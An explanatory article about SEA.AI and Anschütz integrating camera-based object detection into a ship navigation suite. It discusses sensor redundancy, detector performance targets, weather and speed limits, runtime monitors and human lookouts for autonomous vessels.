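In August 2026, the camera company SEA.AI and the navigation equipment maker Anschütz announced a plan to add SEA.AI's detections to Anschütz's Autonomics Navigation Suite, according to MarineLink's *SEA.AI, Anschütz to Integrate Machine Vision into Autonomics Navigation Suite* (2026). In this plan the camera backs up the other sensors, which reverses the usual argument. The companies call radar, AIS and the ENC the "backbone of collision avoidance" and would use the camera to detect what these can miss, such as small objects in radar clutter and buoys that have drifted.

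*SEA.AI and Anschütz to Fuse Machine Vision into Autonomics*, a company press release in The Maritime Executive, illustrates the plan with a ferry crossing a busy strait at night. An unlit fishing boat lies close to the ferry's track. It may have no AIS, and radar may be unable to track it reliably. The camera system detects the boat and passes it to Autonomics as another sensor track. Autonomics then proposes a change of course, which the officer on watch confirms.

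In this encounter, having radar and AIS does not justify a lower performance target for the camera detector, because the ship needs the camera where they fail. If the detector misses the boat, Autonomics has no reliable track to propose a turn from. The announcement gives no detection rates, and the companies were only beginning design and validation.

A builder can still claim that radar backs up the camera when detecting a freighter in fog, and that the camera backs up radar when detecting a wooden boat in clear weather, but the builder needs separate evidence for each claim.

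Modest evidence is easier to justify if the camera is added to a fully crewed bridge. A detector that finds only half the boats that the officer and radar miss still halves the number missed overall, so it could be worth installing long before anyone could show that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000. The benefit disappears if the officer relies on it too much. Suppose the officer and radar together missed 10% of boats before the detector was installed, and now miss 20% because the officer looks out of the window less often. If the detector finds half of those, the ship still misses 10%.

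### Weather limits, monitors and human lookouts

Builders can respond to dependence between the sensors' misses by keeping the ship out of the conditions that cause it. The MASS Code's framework for describing a ship's operation suggests limits on wind, sea state, visibility, darkness and traffic. In the earlier example, a ship that had only easy encounters would have 1 joint miss in 10,000, and the original argument would work.

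The limits have to be very effective, though. If 1 encounter in 100 were still hard, because of a sudden squall or a wrong forecast, the joint miss rate would be 0.18%, or 18 times the target. Under the Code, an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is operating within the conditions it was designed for, which for perception include rain and waves. Weather limits don't help with unfamiliar boats, which a ship can meet on a calm day.

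Lower speed helps in a different way. If the ferry needs two minutes to avoid a boat, it must detect the boat at least 0.6 nautical miles away at 18 knots, but only 0.3 at 9 knots. At half the distance, the boat covers twice as many pixels in each direction and its radar echo is about 16 times as strong, though echoes from waves also grow. The ferry therefore detects some objects in time that it would have detected too late at the higher speed. A builder could use this to justify a weaker performance target at low speed, provided the tests use the same speed and deadline.

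A runtime monitor can limit how long the ship relies on a detector that has developed a fault. It can therefore reduce the need for evidence that the lens will stay clean or that an update will never go wrong. But it reacts slowly and cannot count boats that both sensors miss, so it does not reduce the need for evidence that the detector finds small boats.

A human lookout provides more protection because a person on the bridge can see a boat without the detector. The benefit depends on how many causes of failure the person shares with the sensors. An officer at the window does not rely on the camera's lens or the detector's training images, but darkness and waves can hide a boat from both the officer and the camera. A remote operator who watches the camera's video also relies on its lens, and one who sees only the fused picture cannot see a boat that both channels miss.

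IMO calls for crew and remote operators to have "ample time and sufficient information" to take control. A builder who wants credit for human backup should therefore test whether people find the boats that the sensors miss, unprompted and early enough to turn. Tests in which an alarm first points the operator to the boat would measure only the response to an alarm, and no alarm sounds when all the sensors miss a boat.
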